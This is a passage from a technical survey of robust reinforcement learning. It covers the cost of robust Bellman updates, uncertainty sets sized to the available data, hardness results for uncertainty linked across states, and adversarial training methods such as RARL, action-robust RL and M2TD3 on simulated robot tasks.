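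A fixed policy under observation attack is thus a rectangular robust MDP with one action per state. Its robust Bellman equation is the same as the previous section's equation for the worst attack. In that section's two-step example, the pairs of probabilities of a1 that the attacker can choose in s1 and s2 form a rectangle, and the worst attack is at one of its corners.

Grand-Clément evaluates a fixed policy over a rectangular uncertainty set by treating the adversary as the agent in another MDP, where it chooses among the allowed transition rows. The observation attacker's MDP is built the same way, except that the attacker chooses among false observations, each corresponding to a transition row.

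The parallel holds only for a fixed policy. In a robust MDP, the set U stays the same whatever the agent does, but under observation attack the set of chains depends on the policy. A policy that ignores its observations, for example, reduces the set to a single chain. To cover every possible policy, a fixed set would have to include the transition row of every action at each state where the attacker can show a false observation. The adversary could then in effect choose the agent's actions at those states, so the resulting bound would be valid but nearly useless.

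The agent also can't see the true state. The robust Bellman equation assumes the agent can choose π(· | s) separately for each s, but under observation attack the agent uses the same π(· | ŝ) in every state that the attacker can disguise as ŝ. This is why no memoryless policy was best from every state in the last section's three-state task. Only the attacker can optimise state by state, so the best attack is much easier to compute than the best defence.

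### What a robust update costs

In an MDP with n states and m actions, an ordinary sweep averages the values of n possible next states for each of the nm state-action pairs, which takes about n²m multiplications. A robust sweep also has to find the worst-case transition probabilities for each pair, which adds little computation for several common uncertainty sets.

An L1 set contains every p for which the absolute differences from the estimated probabilities p̂ add up to at most δ. The adversary does the most damage by moving δ/2 of the probability from the best next states to the worst one. Suppose next states worth 10, 6 and 0 have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and δ is 0.4. The adversary moves 0.2 from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected value from 8.2 to 6.2. Raising a failure probability from 0.1 to 0.3, as in the route example, also uses a δ of 0.4. Most of the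 extra computation is sorting the n next states by value, which takes about n log n operations. If rewards don't depend on the next state, one sort per sweep is enough for all state-action pairs.

A KL set contains every p whose KL divergence from p̂ is at most t. Write v(s′) for R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′). The lowest expected value over the set is then:

max over β ≥ 0 of { −βt − β log Σₛ′ p̂(s′) exp(−v(s′)/β) }.

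This problem has only one unknown, β, whereas the adversary's problem had n. Bisection can find β with about n operations per step. The worst probabilities are proportional to p̂(s′) exp(−v(s′)/β), so the adversary shifts probability smoothly towards low-value states. If a next state's estimated probability is zero, its worst-case probability is also zero, so a KL set of this form excludes any transition absent from the data, while an L1 set can include such transitions.

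The last column of this table is for 1,000 states and 10 actions, ignoring constant factors:

| Set for each state-action pair | Operations per pair | Operations per sweep |
|---|---|---|
| One known model | n | 10⁷ |
| A list of K models | Kn | 5 × 10⁷ for K = 5 |
| L1 | n log n | 10⁸ |
| KL | n × number of halvings | 2 × 10⁸ for 20 halvings |

Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short version of their work, conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". (The total operation counts printed there seem to omit a factor of n, for ordinary and robust methods alike, so the comparison still holds.)

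Iyengar's timings are less favourable. They are for a set based on squared differences, whose updates also take about n log n operations per pair. At 500 states, robust sweeps took almost twice as long as ordinary ones. At 2,000 states, the whole robust calculation took 650 seconds, nearly five times as long as the 136 seconds for the ordinary one. The ratio of robust to ordinary time grew much faster than log n, though it stayed below log n. Iyengar had not optimised the code and called the results preliminary. Policy iteration needed about four rounds at 2,000 states and took half as long as the robust sweeps.

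S-rectangular sets are harder to handle because each update must find the best mixture of actions. For L1 sets, *Partial Policy Iteration for Robust MDPs* breaks this problem into a series of sa-rectangular problems. Its method for solving those takes time roughly proportional to the number of states and actions, while a general linear-programming solver can take time proportional to the fourth power of that number. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) develops a single framework for a broad class of s-rectangular sets.

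### How much data a useful set needs

The size of a set should reflect how much data lies behind the estimates. Iyengar gives a rule for KL sets. Suppose the record contains N transitions from a state-action pair that has k possible next states. The set then contains the true probabilities with a chance of about 95% if:

t = q/(2N),

where q is the value that a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom stays below 95% of the time. For a step that either succeeds or fails, q is 3.84.

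Applied to the route, the rule shows how more data can change the decision. Suppose a tenth of the recorded attempts at each step failed:

| Recorded attempts at each step | Highest failure probability in the set | Worst-case value of the route |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or 13 | 0.30 | 4.9 |
| 29 | 0.225 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0.164 | 7.0 |

With more than about 29 attempts at each step, the route's worst-case return exceeds the certain 6, though the chi-squared approximation is rough for the smaller samples. The 95% confidence level applies to each step separately, so if the two records are independent, the chance that both sets contain the true probabilities is about 90%.

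The amount of data required grows quickly with the number of possible next states. If a state-action pair can lead to any of 1,000 states, q is about 1,074, so a t of 0.01 takes about 54,000 recorded transitions, and the adversary can still move up to about 7% of the probability. With 10 actions there are 10,000 such pairs, which need about 540 million transitions. For the same t, this total grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Requiring 95% confidence in all 10,000 pairs at once takes only about 13% more data. These amounts are enough for a guarantee of this kind, but finding a good policy may take far less data, since the policy may never visit most of the states. Much less data is also enough when each action has only a few possible outcomes.

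Iyengar tested such sets on random problems in which the agent must decide when to stop. One problem had 100 states, with probabilities estimated from a million recorded transitions. The robust policy, built for 95% confidence, earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy under the estimated probabilities, but its worst-case return was more than 2.5 times as high. The formula printed for the ordinary policy's worst case is presumably a misprint, because it is the robust recursion and would make the two worst-case returns equal. Iyengar suggests that the robust policy improves the worst case so much, with so little loss under the estimated probabilities, because it differs from the ordinary policy in only a few critical states. The tests did not measure either policy's return under the true probabilities that generated the data, which would matter most to a user.

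### Too many states for a table

Robots have far too many states for these methods. Hopper, the one-legged robot from earlier sections, has 11 state variables. Dividing each into 10 levels gives 10¹¹ states, and storing one 8-byte value for each state takes 800 gigabytes. Hopper's three joint torques, at 10 levels each, give 1,000 actions. A full ordinary sweep would then take 10²⁵ multiplications, and the calculation needs hundreds of sweeps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ multiplications a second would need nearly four months for each one.

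Such a calculation could skip most of the table, because each action leads to only a few next states. With 100 possible next states per pair, a sweep would take 10¹⁶ multiplications, which is feasible. But 10 levels per variable are probably too coarse for balancing on one leg, and using 20 would multiply the number of states by 2¹¹ = 2,048. Ant has 111 observed variables, so it would have 10¹¹¹ states even at 10 levels. Methods for robots therefore replace the table of values with neural networks, and generally lose the guarantee.

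### Policy gradients and when they fail

Ordinary deep reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by gradient steps instead of solving a Bellman equation. A robust version, for a policy stored as a table of action probabilities, repeats these steps:

1. Find the model in U that gives the current policy its lowest return.
2. Compute the ordinary policy gradient under that model. For each probability π(a | s), it equals d(s)Q(s, a)/(1 − γ), where d(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in s.
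3. Change the policy slightly in that direction, then adjust it so that the probabilities at each state still add up to 1.

If several models tie for the worst, any average of their gradients is a subgradient and can take the gradient's place.

Finding the worst model can be the slow part. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for the worst model when the uncertainty set limits the distance from a nominal model, as an L1 set does. The formula shifts probability from next states with high worst-case value to those with low value. The direction of the shift is the same for every state-action pair, and only its size varies.

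The worst-case update is then an ordinary update minus a penalty. For an L1 set, the penalty is γδ/2 times the difference between the highest and lowest values of V. In the L1 example above, the values already included the discount, so the penalty is 0.2 × (10 − 0) = 2, which matches the drop from 8.2 to 6.2.

With this formula, a gradient update for n states and m actions takes about n²m operations, as in an ordinary MDP. General convex optimisation takes about n⁴m operations for sa-rectangular sets and n⁴m³ for s-rectangular ones, ignoring a factor that depends on the desired accuracy. With 100 states and 10 actions, the three counts are 10⁵, 10⁹ and 10¹¹ respectively. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the formula made updates about 100 times faster than earlier robust gradient methods.

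The formula ignores the rule that probabilities can't be negative. If the best next state had a probability of only 0.1 in the L1 example, the formula would still subtract 0.2 from it. Kumar and colleagues accept that the set may include absurd models and make the policy more cautious than necessary.

An easily computed gradient is useful only if following it leads to a good policy. In an ordinary MDP it does if every state has some chance of being the starting state, because any policy that small changes cannot improve is then optimal. Several papers claimed to extend this result to robust MDPs with almost any uncertainty set, and Kumar and colleagues relied on one of them. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) showed that the general claim is false and corrected earlier papers, including one of Kitamura's own.

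The counterexample has three states, two actions and two possible models, and the agent minimizes cost instead of maximizing reward. Always choosing a1 has a worst-case cost of 0.1, while always choosing a2 has a worst-case cost of 0.505. But any small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, because it raises the cost under at least one of the two models. If subgradient descent starts at the second policy with a small enough step size η, no action probability ever moves more than 3η from its starting value, so the agent never finds the better policy.

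Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard for finite lists of models that are not rectangular, so choosing a better starting point or step size is not enough to fix the failure in general.

They also prove the guarantee for sa-rectangular sets and for any set in which each policy has a single worst model. In these cases, finding a policy within ε of the best takes a number of steps at most proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε can take 16 times as many steps.

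Robust Bellman sweeps find the optimal policy for a convex s-rectangular set if the problem is small enough to store in a table. Gradient methods are more practical for large problems, but nobody has yet proved that they can't get stuck at a poor policy for s-rectangular sets in general.

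## Worst-case return when uncertainty is linked across states

A rectangular set lets the adversary choose separately at each state, but real uncertainty is often shared across states. A delivery van, for example, meets roughly the same unknown friction on every bend of a wet road. Too little friction makes it skid, while a lot of friction on a sharp bend can tip it over. A rectangular set allows the road to be slippery at one bend and grippy at the next, so the van's policy has to handle a combination that a single friction coefficient can't produce.

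A rectangular set isn't always too pessimistic when the uncertainty has a shared cause. If the van only has to brake, low friction is worst in every state, so the adversary would choose the same value everywhere even if it were free to vary it.

### What independent worst cases cost

The route in the last section pays 10 if both of its steps succeed, and the alternative always pays 6. When each step's failure probability could independently be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, the route's worst-case value was 4.9, so the agent declined it. Now suppose the two probabilities can add up to at most 0.4, perhaps because one storm can hit either step but not both.

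With failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, the route is worth 10(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For a given total, this value is smallest when the probabilities are as unequal as possible. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.2 give 6.4, while 0.1 and 0.3 give 10 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 6.3. The worst case is therefore 6.3, and the agent should take the route.

The robust Bellman equation still gives 4.9, because it prepares for 0.3 at both steps, a total of 0.6 that the set excludes.

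The error grows with the length of the route. Over ten steps, if only one failure probability can rise to 0.3, the worst-case value is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.7 = 2.71. If all ten can rise, it is 0.28.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) make a geometric argument about this pessimism in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The linked set is like a ball, and the smallest rectangular set around it is like a cube whose corners stand for models in which everything goes wrong at once. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, but a ball fills only 0.25% of its cube in 10 dimensions and about one part in 40 million in 20 dimensions. They prove that the share of the rectangular set filled by the linked set also shrinks exponentially with the number of states.

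However, volume is only a rough guide to lost return, because the worst case depends on a single model. The corners lower the worst-case return only if they contain a worse model than any in the ball, and for the braking van they do not.

### Hedging between states

Linking uncertainty across states can also change which policy is best. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, two states share an unknown parameter p between 0 and 1, and the episode ends after one action. In s0, the agent's best action earns 1 − p on average. In s1, the agent can choose a safe action that earns 0 or a risky one that earns 2p − 1 on average.

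An agent that knows it will start in s1 should play safe, since the gamble could cost it 1. But suppose it starts in either state with probability 1/2. If it always plays safe in s1, its worst-case return is 0, at p = 1. If it gambles half the time, its expected return is:

½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = ¼, whatever p is.

The gamble works as insurance because it yields the most when s0 yields the least. If p could differ between the two states, the adversary would set it to 1 in s0 and 0 in s1, and the gamble would give no protection.

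When uncertainty is linked across states, there may be no single policy with the best worst-case return for every starting distribution. Such a policy always exists if the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular, meaning that each state's uncertainty is independent of the others'. Grand-Clément proves that, with at least two states and two actions, no other closed convex sets guarantee such a policy for all rewards and discount factors.

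### Why evaluating one policy can be NP-hard

With a linked set, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this by adapting work by Joel Goh and coauthors, which turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem, already known to be hard, into such a calculation. The problem is to decide, given n cities and a list of one-way roads, whether any tour visits every city exactly once and returns to its start.

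The matching robust MDP has one state for each city and only one action, so there is only one policy. The agent starts in city s0 and earns 1 whenever it is there. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities under two rules:

- The agent moves only along roads, and the probabilities out of each city add up to 1.
- The probabilities into each city also add up to 1.

The rule about probabilities into each city links the states, because the higher the probability of moving from one city to a destination, the lower it can be from the others. Without that rule, the uncertainty set would be rectangular and the adversary's problem would be an ordinary MDP.

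The adversary does best by keeping the agent away from s0 for as long as possible. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Because the probabilities into each city add up to 1, the agent spends equal time, in the long run, in every city it can reach from s0. It therefore returns to s0 after at most n steps on average.
2. If a trip back to s0 takes τ steps, it multiplies all later rewards by γ^τ. The return is 1/(1 − E[γ^τ]), where E denotes the average. Since γ^τ is a convex function of τ, its average is smallest, for a given average trip, when every trip takes equally long. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals this only if every trip takes exactly n steps.
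3. If a tour exists, the adversary can send the agent round it and reach this minimum.
4. Conversely, suppose some allowed probabilities reach the minimum. By a theorem of Birkhoff, they are a weighted mixture of fixed plans, each of which sends every city to a different next city along a road. If the loop through s0 in any of these plans missed a city, the agent would sometimes return early. So the loop visits all n cities, and it is a tour.

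For four cities and γ = 0.9, the minimum return is 2.91. If the roads join the cities only in two separate pairs, the agent is back in s0 every second step and earns 5.26.

An algorithm that determines whether the worst-case return is as low as 1/(1 − γⁿ) would therefore solve the puzzle. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm works for all linked sets. The proof does not establish how long the best algorithm must take, and particular sets may be easy to evaluate. The set in the proof is convex and has a short description, so neither property guarantees that evaluation is easy.

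If there are only a few possible models, this difficulty doesn't arise, because one can compute the policy's return under each model and take the lowest. Finding the best policy may still be hard, and Grand-Clément reports that it is NP-hard in general for just two models when the policy may use memory. Besides the hardness result in the last section, Kitamura and colleagues prove another for tasks whose transition uncertainty is sa-rectangular but whose costs come from a finite list that links the states, so making only the transitions rectangular is not enough to avoid hardness.

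### Learning which model is true

In Grand-Clément's example, mentioned in the first section, memory helps because the first outcome reveals the adversary's model. In one of the two possible models, action a1 leads from s0 to a good state G and a2 leads to a bad state B. The other model swaps these destinations. Leaving G earns 1, leaving B earns nothing, and both lead back to s0.

A memoryless policy can do no better than toss a coin on every visit to s0. It reaches G half the time, so at γ = 0.9 it guarantees:

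½ × 0.9/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.37.

A policy with memory tosses a coin once, sees where the action leads, and from then on takes the action that leads to G. It guarantees:

0.9 × [½ + 0.9²/(1 − 0.9²)] ≈ 4.29.

An agent that knew the model from the start would earn 4.74, so learning costs it only half of the first reward.

The set is s-rectangular, since only one state is uncertain, but memory still helps because the set isn't convex. If the adversary could mix the models, it could make both actions lead to G half the time. The agent would then have nothing to learn and could guarantee at most 2.37.

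When several states share a parameter, memory can help even if the uncertainty set is convex. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the next state is s0 with an unknown probability p and s1 otherwise, whatever the current state and action. The agent bets on whether it will stay where it is or move. The reward is 1 for a correct bet on moving, 0 for a correct bet on staying, and −1 for a wrong bet.

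The best memoryless policy bets on staying with probability 2/3. It loses 1/3 per step on average, which gives a return of −3.33 at γ = 0.9. A better policy does the same for two steps and then always bets that the next state will be the one it reached first. If p is high, that state was probably s0, which is also the right bet from then on. This policy's worst case is p = 1/2, where its return is −2.66.

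### An adversary that changes the model over time

Learning helps only if the model stays the same. If the adversary can choose a new model from the set at every step, the first outcome in the two-model example gives no information about the next, and the agent can again do no better than toss a coin every time.

An adversary that can switch models between steps also makes the cap on the route's failure probabilities ineffective. It can use the model with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 for the first step, then the model with 0.1 and 0.3 for the second. Both models satisfy the cap, but the agent faces a 0.3 chance of failure at both steps, so the route is worth 4.9 again.

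Grand-Clément shows that how far this goes depends on what the adversary sees before it chooses:

| What the adversary sees before choosing | Harm to a memoryless policy |
|---|---|
| Current state and action | Same as a fixed model from the smallest sa-rectangular set containing U |
| Current state only | Same as a fixed model from the smallest s-rectangular set containing U |
| Neither, only the earlier states and actions | At least as much as a fixed model from U, and sometimes much more |

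An adversary that sees the current state thus gains as much from changing the model as it would from a rectangular set. An adversary that doesn't see the state knows only the probability of each state, so it faces a partially observable MDP. The agent's best policy may then depend on time. In one small example with γ = 1/2, a policy that uses a different rule at the first step guarantees a return of 5/16, while the best policy that depends only on the current state guarantees 3/10.

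An adversary that can change its choice over time can do far more damage than one that can't, even if it doesn't see the current state. Suppose an agent starts in s0, one of two states, and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. The adversary picks the probability of going to s0, which must be the same from both states. If it can change this probability at each step, it can make the agent alternate between the states and earn nothing. If it must fix the probability in advance, its best choice is about 0.47, which still leaves the agent an expected discounted return of 4.99 at γ = 0.9.

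The choice of adversary should depend on the physical cause of the uncertainty. Tyre wear hardly changes during a trip, so a rectangular set, which allows it to change from bend to bend, may be far too cautious. Gusts of wind change from moment to moment, so a rectangular set may be about right for them.

### What dynamic programming requires

As the last section noted, Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct worst case in general only for rectangular sets. Their argument uses a condition they call simultaneous solvability. The equation finds a separate minimum at each state, so it is correct only if one model in the set attains all those minima. In the capped route no model does, because the minima require a failure probability of 0.3 at both steps, which the cap rules out.

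Whenever a convex set of models is not rectangular, minimizing separately at each state gives, for some rewards, a lower value than any single model in the set. Some allowed transition probabilities from different states then combine into a model outside the set. Since the set is convex, a hyperplane separates it from that model, and the hyperplane's equation gives the rewards.

"In general" here means for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution. The equation can still be correct for a linked set in a particular task, as it is for the braking van. If a set is not convex, the theorem applies to its convex hull, which is the set plus all mixtures of its members.

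Several proposals try to keep some of the link between states without making the problem intractable.

### Shared factors

In an r-rectangular set, every state-action pair's transition probabilities are a mixture of the same r distributions, known as factors:

P(s′ | s, a) = u₁(s, a) w₁(s′) + … + uᵣ(s, a) wᵣ(s′).

The designer knows the weights u but not the factors w, and the adversary may choose each factor independently from its own set. Changing one factor changes the transitions at every state-action pair that uses it. For example, a patient's next state of health might be a mixture of a few typical courses of a disease, with known weights that depend on the patient's condition and treatment.

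If rewards don't depend on the next state, such sets are easy to handle, because each possible next state has the same value in V whichever state-action pair led to it. The factor that is worst for one pair is therefore worst for all of them, and the adversary has to solve only r small minimisation problems per sweep.

But this also means that the link never limits the adversary. Every memoryless policy has the same worst-case return over the r-rectangular set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that evaluating policies with these sets is no different from evaluating them with rectangular ones, though the sets can still be useful for describing uncertainty. If the weights are known, a designer with 10,000 state-action pairs and 20 factors needs to estimate only 20 distributions, which could make the set much smaller to begin with.

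If rewards do depend on the next state, which next states are bad can vary from pair to pair, and the difficulties return. The betting example above has just one factor, and its best policy needs memory. Grand-Clément also shows that evaluating a policy can be NP-hard with one factor, using a proof that OpenAI's ChatGPT found.

### A limited number of deviations

The "lightning does not strike twice" model lets the adversary depart from a nominal model at most K times in an episode. The agent sees how many departures have occurred. Adding this count to the state makes dynamic programming work again, but it multiplies the number of states by K + 1.

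On the route, let K = 1 and let a departure raise one failure probability from 0.1 to 0.3. Working backwards:

1. Before the second step, the route is worth 7 if the adversary can still depart and 9 if it can't.
2. Before the first step, the adversary can depart at once, which leaves 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, or wait, which leaves 0.9 × 7 = 6.3.

Either way the route is worth 6.3, the same as with the cap.

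A k-rectangular set generalises this idea for tasks of fixed length in which the agent never visits a state twice. Once the adversary has fixed the transition probabilities at some states, its options at the others must form one of at most k sets. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because earlier choices never affect later options. A limit of K departures gives k = K + 1. The capped route has no finite k, because every value of the first failure probability leaves a different range for the second.

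Both models assume that the agent learns the adversary's past choices, and not just their outcomes. One failed step doesn't reveal whether the chance of failure was 0.1 or 0.3. The assumption is reasonable when a departure has a visible cause, such as a storm, but otherwise the agent may not have the count that its policy needs. (This doesn't matter on the route, where the agent makes only one decision, at the start.)

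### One budget for the whole model

Kumar and colleagues study sets in which all the transition probabilities share a single budget:

U = { P : ‖P − P̂‖ₚ ≤ β }.

Here P̂ is the nominal model, and the Lₚ norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the total change across all states and actions. For p = 1 it adds up the absolute changes, and for p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares. The capped route is an example with p = 1. The table compares it with other limits on how far each failure probability can rise above 0.1:

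| Limit on the two rises | Worst failure probabilities | Value of the route |
|---|---|---|
| No rise | 0.1 and 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Sum at most 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Sum of squares at most 0.2² | 0.241 and 0.241 | 5.75 |
| Each at most 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 4.9 |

The agent's best choice depends on how the budget adds up across steps. If the budget limits the sum of squares, the adversary does better by spreading the rise over both steps, so the agent should take the certain 6.

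To evaluate a policy, Kumar and colleagues consider every way to divide the budget among the state-action pairs. Each division b gives an sa-rectangular set, and together these sets make up U. Since the worst model in such a set shifts probability in the same direction at every pair, the worst-case return is:

J − γ · max over b and k of { (k·v)(d·b) / (1 + γ k·v_b) }.

J is the nominal return and v is the nominal value function. The vector k is the direction of the shift, from next states with high values to those with low values, and d is the discounted time the policy spends at each pair. The adversary gains by using its budget on the pairs the policy visits often. The denominator accounts for the shift's effect on which states the agent visits. In it, v_b is the policy's value function with b as the reward.

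Like the formula in the last section, this one leaves out the constraint that probabilities can't be negative. That constraint affects the route, because the first step has zero probability of leading straight to the prize, so the values in the table come from direct calculation.

It isn't clear how hard such sets are in general. The original NP-hardness proof, by Wiesemann and colleagues, translates the constraints of a hard integer problem into flat faces of the uncertainty set. A set with an L₂ budget is a ball and has no flat faces, while an L₁ budget translates into only one simple constraint. Kumar and colleagues infer that the proof doesn't apply and that these sets are "potentially tractable", though even if the proof doesn't apply, there may be no polynomial-time algorithm. They also report that their evaluation algorithm clearly outperforms brute-force search.

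Finding a good policy is a further problem, for which Kumar and colleagues rely on the general guarantee for gradient descent that Kitamura and colleagues have since refuted.

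## Training against an opponent that disturbs the environment

Exact methods need a table of states, which is infeasible for a robot, and linked uncertainty can make them unworkable even when the table is small. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the minimum over transition models with a search. Usually a second neural network controls some part of the physics and learns to lower the agent's return. ATLA similarly trained an attacker to produce false observations, but here the agent sees the true state and the attacker disturbs the environment.

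### RARL: forces in place of unknown physics

A designer can rarely list every way a real robot will differ from the simulated one. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) borrowed from control theory the idea of treating modelling errors as extra forces. Suppose the agent pushes a 5 kg cart with 100 newtons, which accelerates it at 20 m/s². The same push would accelerate a 6.25 kg cart at 16 m/s². The 5 kg cart would also accelerate at 16 m/s² if an opponent pushed back with 20 newtons.

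The match is imperfect. To imitate the heavier cart, the opponent must always push back with a fifth of the agent's force, so it must predict the agent's action. It can also imitate a heavy cart at one moment and a light one at the next, whereas a real cart's mass stays fixed. The opponent chooses a force at each state independently and without seeing the agent's current action, so its choices form what earlier sections called an s-rectangular set.

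Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains the agent and opponent networks in turn, as ATLA later did with an opponent that falsifies observations. In each round, TRPO first updates the agent on a set number of batches while the opponent is frozen, then updates the opponent on its own batches while the agent is frozen.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone. The table shows where the opponent could push, and the return of the best agent of each kind with no disturbance:

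| Task | Where the opponent pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer (three links in a thick fluid) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL's best agents were thus about as good as the other method's best agents on three tasks and better on two. On average over all 50 agents, RARL did better on every task except the pendulum, which both methods solved.

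To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues trained each agent with standard physics and then changed the mass of its torso (or of the pole), the friction, or both. RARL agents kept more of their return than TRPO agents as mass or friction moved away from the training value. In tests on Hopper and HalfCheetah that changed both, RARL agents earned more at most combinations of mass and friction. This is good evidence that training against disturbing forces also helps when the physics changes, but the only baseline was TRPO, which is not designed for robustness.

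The forces the opponent learns to apply suggest some planning on its part. When the cart moves fast under an upright pole, the opponent pushes the pole in the direction of travel. The agent must then speed up to keep the pole from falling, which may take the cart off its track. Pushing the other way would do less harm, because the agent could recover by slowing down.

### Disturbing the action

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) instead let the opponent interfere with the agent's actions. They define two versions, each with one parameter, written here as ρ.

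In the probabilistic version, the opponent's action replaces the agent's with probability ρ. If the opponent picks action ā in state s with probability ψ(ā | s), the agent in effect faces this transition model:

P′(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ρ) P(s′ | s, a) + ρ Σ ψ(ā | s) P(s′ | s, ā), where the sum is over ā.

If ψ can be any of the opponent's policies, the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular, so this is a robust MDP in which the reward changes along with the action. The designer chooses only ρ, and the task's actions determine the rest of the set. As with any action disturbance, the set excludes changes such as an icy surface.

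The robust Bellman equation becomes very simple. If Q(s, a) is the value of carrying out a and then continuing under the same threat, then:

V(s) = (1 − ρ) max over a of Q(s, a) + ρ min over ā of Q(s, ā).

The agent's best action does not depend on the opponent's, so some deterministic policy is optimal. The second term makes the agent avoid places where a single bad action is disastrous. Suppose ρ is 0.1. A narrow road whose best and worst actions are worth 100 and −500 has a value of 40. A wider road whose best and worst actions are worth 60 and 0 has a value of 54, so the agent should take the wider one.

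In the noisy version, the environment carries out the mixture (1 − ρ)a + ρā. With ρ = 0.1 and an opponent that always chooses ā = −a, a push of 100 newtons becomes one of 80, as it did with the heavier cart.

Here the agent may need to randomise. Suppose the agent and the opponent each pick a number between −1 and 1, the environment carries out the average of the two, and the reward is the square of that average. If the agent's choice is fixed, the opponent can pick the opposite number and reduce the reward to zero. An agent that picks −1 or 1 with equal probability receives at least ¼ on average.

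Tessler and colleagues prove that a form of policy iteration converges for the probabilistic version. Each round solves the task against the current opponent, then moves the opponent's policy a fraction w of the way towards its best one-step reply. Each round multiplies the error by at most 1 − w + γw, which at γ = 0.99 is 0.99 for w = 1 and 0.999 for w = 0.1. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) later gave an algorithm for fixed-length tasks that needs about as little data as any algorithm could.

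Tessler and colleagues call their neural-network version a heuristic. It trains the agent and the opponent with DDPG, taking several gradient steps for the agent and then one for the opponent. They chose its settings on Hopper and reused them on the other tasks. On most tasks, both variants beat ordinary DDPG under changed mass and random action noise, and also with no disturbance. On InvertedPendulum, the probabilistic variant did worse than ordinary DDPG, perhaps because the opponent was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole.

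In another experiment, the opponent received more updates than the agent. In theory, the order of optimisation makes no difference to the probabilistic version, but the agents performed worse. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the agent had too few updates, or that a better-trained opponent drove it faster towards a poor policy.

### What a learned opponent leaves out

As with observation attacks, the agent's return against a trained opponent is only an upper bound on its worst-case return, because the set may contain a model under which the agent does worse. Neither RARL nor action-robust DDPG gives a lower bound. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, call the unexplored parts of the set "blind spots" and suggest that these can make training unstable or the agent too cautious.

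Taking turns can also fail to settle, even in a problem with an obvious solution. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, give an example in which the agent picks x to maximise, and the opponent picks y to minimise:

y² − x² + cxy.

The solution is x = y = 0. If the two sides take turns making their best reply, the agent sets x = cy/2 and the opponent sets y = −cx/2, so each round multiplies x by −c²/4. With c = 1, x shrinks quickly to zero. With c = 2, it alternates between two values forever, and with c = 4, it grows without bound, going from 2 to −8 to 32. If both sides instead take gradient steps at the same time, with step size 0.1, the distance from the solution falls by about 11% per step even at c = 4.

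In RARL, each side's turn ends well before it reaches a best reply. This reduces the problem, but each side still learns in an environment that changes whenever the other side does. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that RARL can be unstable even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, one of the simplest cases in control theory. The opponent may also learn faster than the agent and overwhelm it. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) changes the objective to restrain an opponent that applies forces, and reports better robustness to forces and to incorrect masses, most clearly on a double pendulum.

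### Searching over physical parameters

If only a few fixed numbers are uncertain, such as a robot's mass and friction, the opponent doesn't need a policy. M2TD3 (Tanabe et al.) searches for the single setting ω of these numbers that is worst over a whole episode. The same ω applies in every state, a link between states that per-step opponents ignore.

M2TD3 builds on TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG, and gives the critic a third input, so that Q(s, a, ω) estimates return under physics parameters ω. Training adjusts the policy to raise this estimate and ω to lower it, both by small gradient steps. A single candidate for ω could get stuck at a setting that is bad but not the worst, so the method keeps five. Each update uses the candidate that is currently worst, and a random setting replaces any candidate that drifts close to another or is rarely the worst.

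Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with domain randomisation, which draws random physics parameters for each episode and maximises the average return. They tested each agent on every combination of ten values per parameter. Each cell below gives the return at the worst combination, then the average over all combinations. The number after each task is the number of parameters that vary.

| Task | M2TD3 | Domain randomisation | RARL variant |
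|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum, 1 | 822 / 966 | 318 / 932 | 153 / 421 |
| Ant, 2 | 4,130 / 5,440 | 1,640 / 6,320 | −1,770 / −1,000 |
| Walker2d, 2 | 3,140 / 4,720 | 2,310 / 4,540 | 60 / 260 |
| HalfCheetah, 3 | 930 / 3,790 | 1,090 / 5,540 | −810 / −210 |

M2TD3 had the better worst case on 13 of 19 tasks, and randomisation did on the other six. The RARL results are weak evidence about Pinto and colleagues' method, because this variant set physical parameters instead of applying forces and used DDPG instead of TRPO. They do help isolate the effect of training the agent and adversary in turns, since a version of M2TD3 was also built on DDPG. That version had a better worst case than the RARL variant on all 19 tasks.

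### Limiting how fast the physics can change

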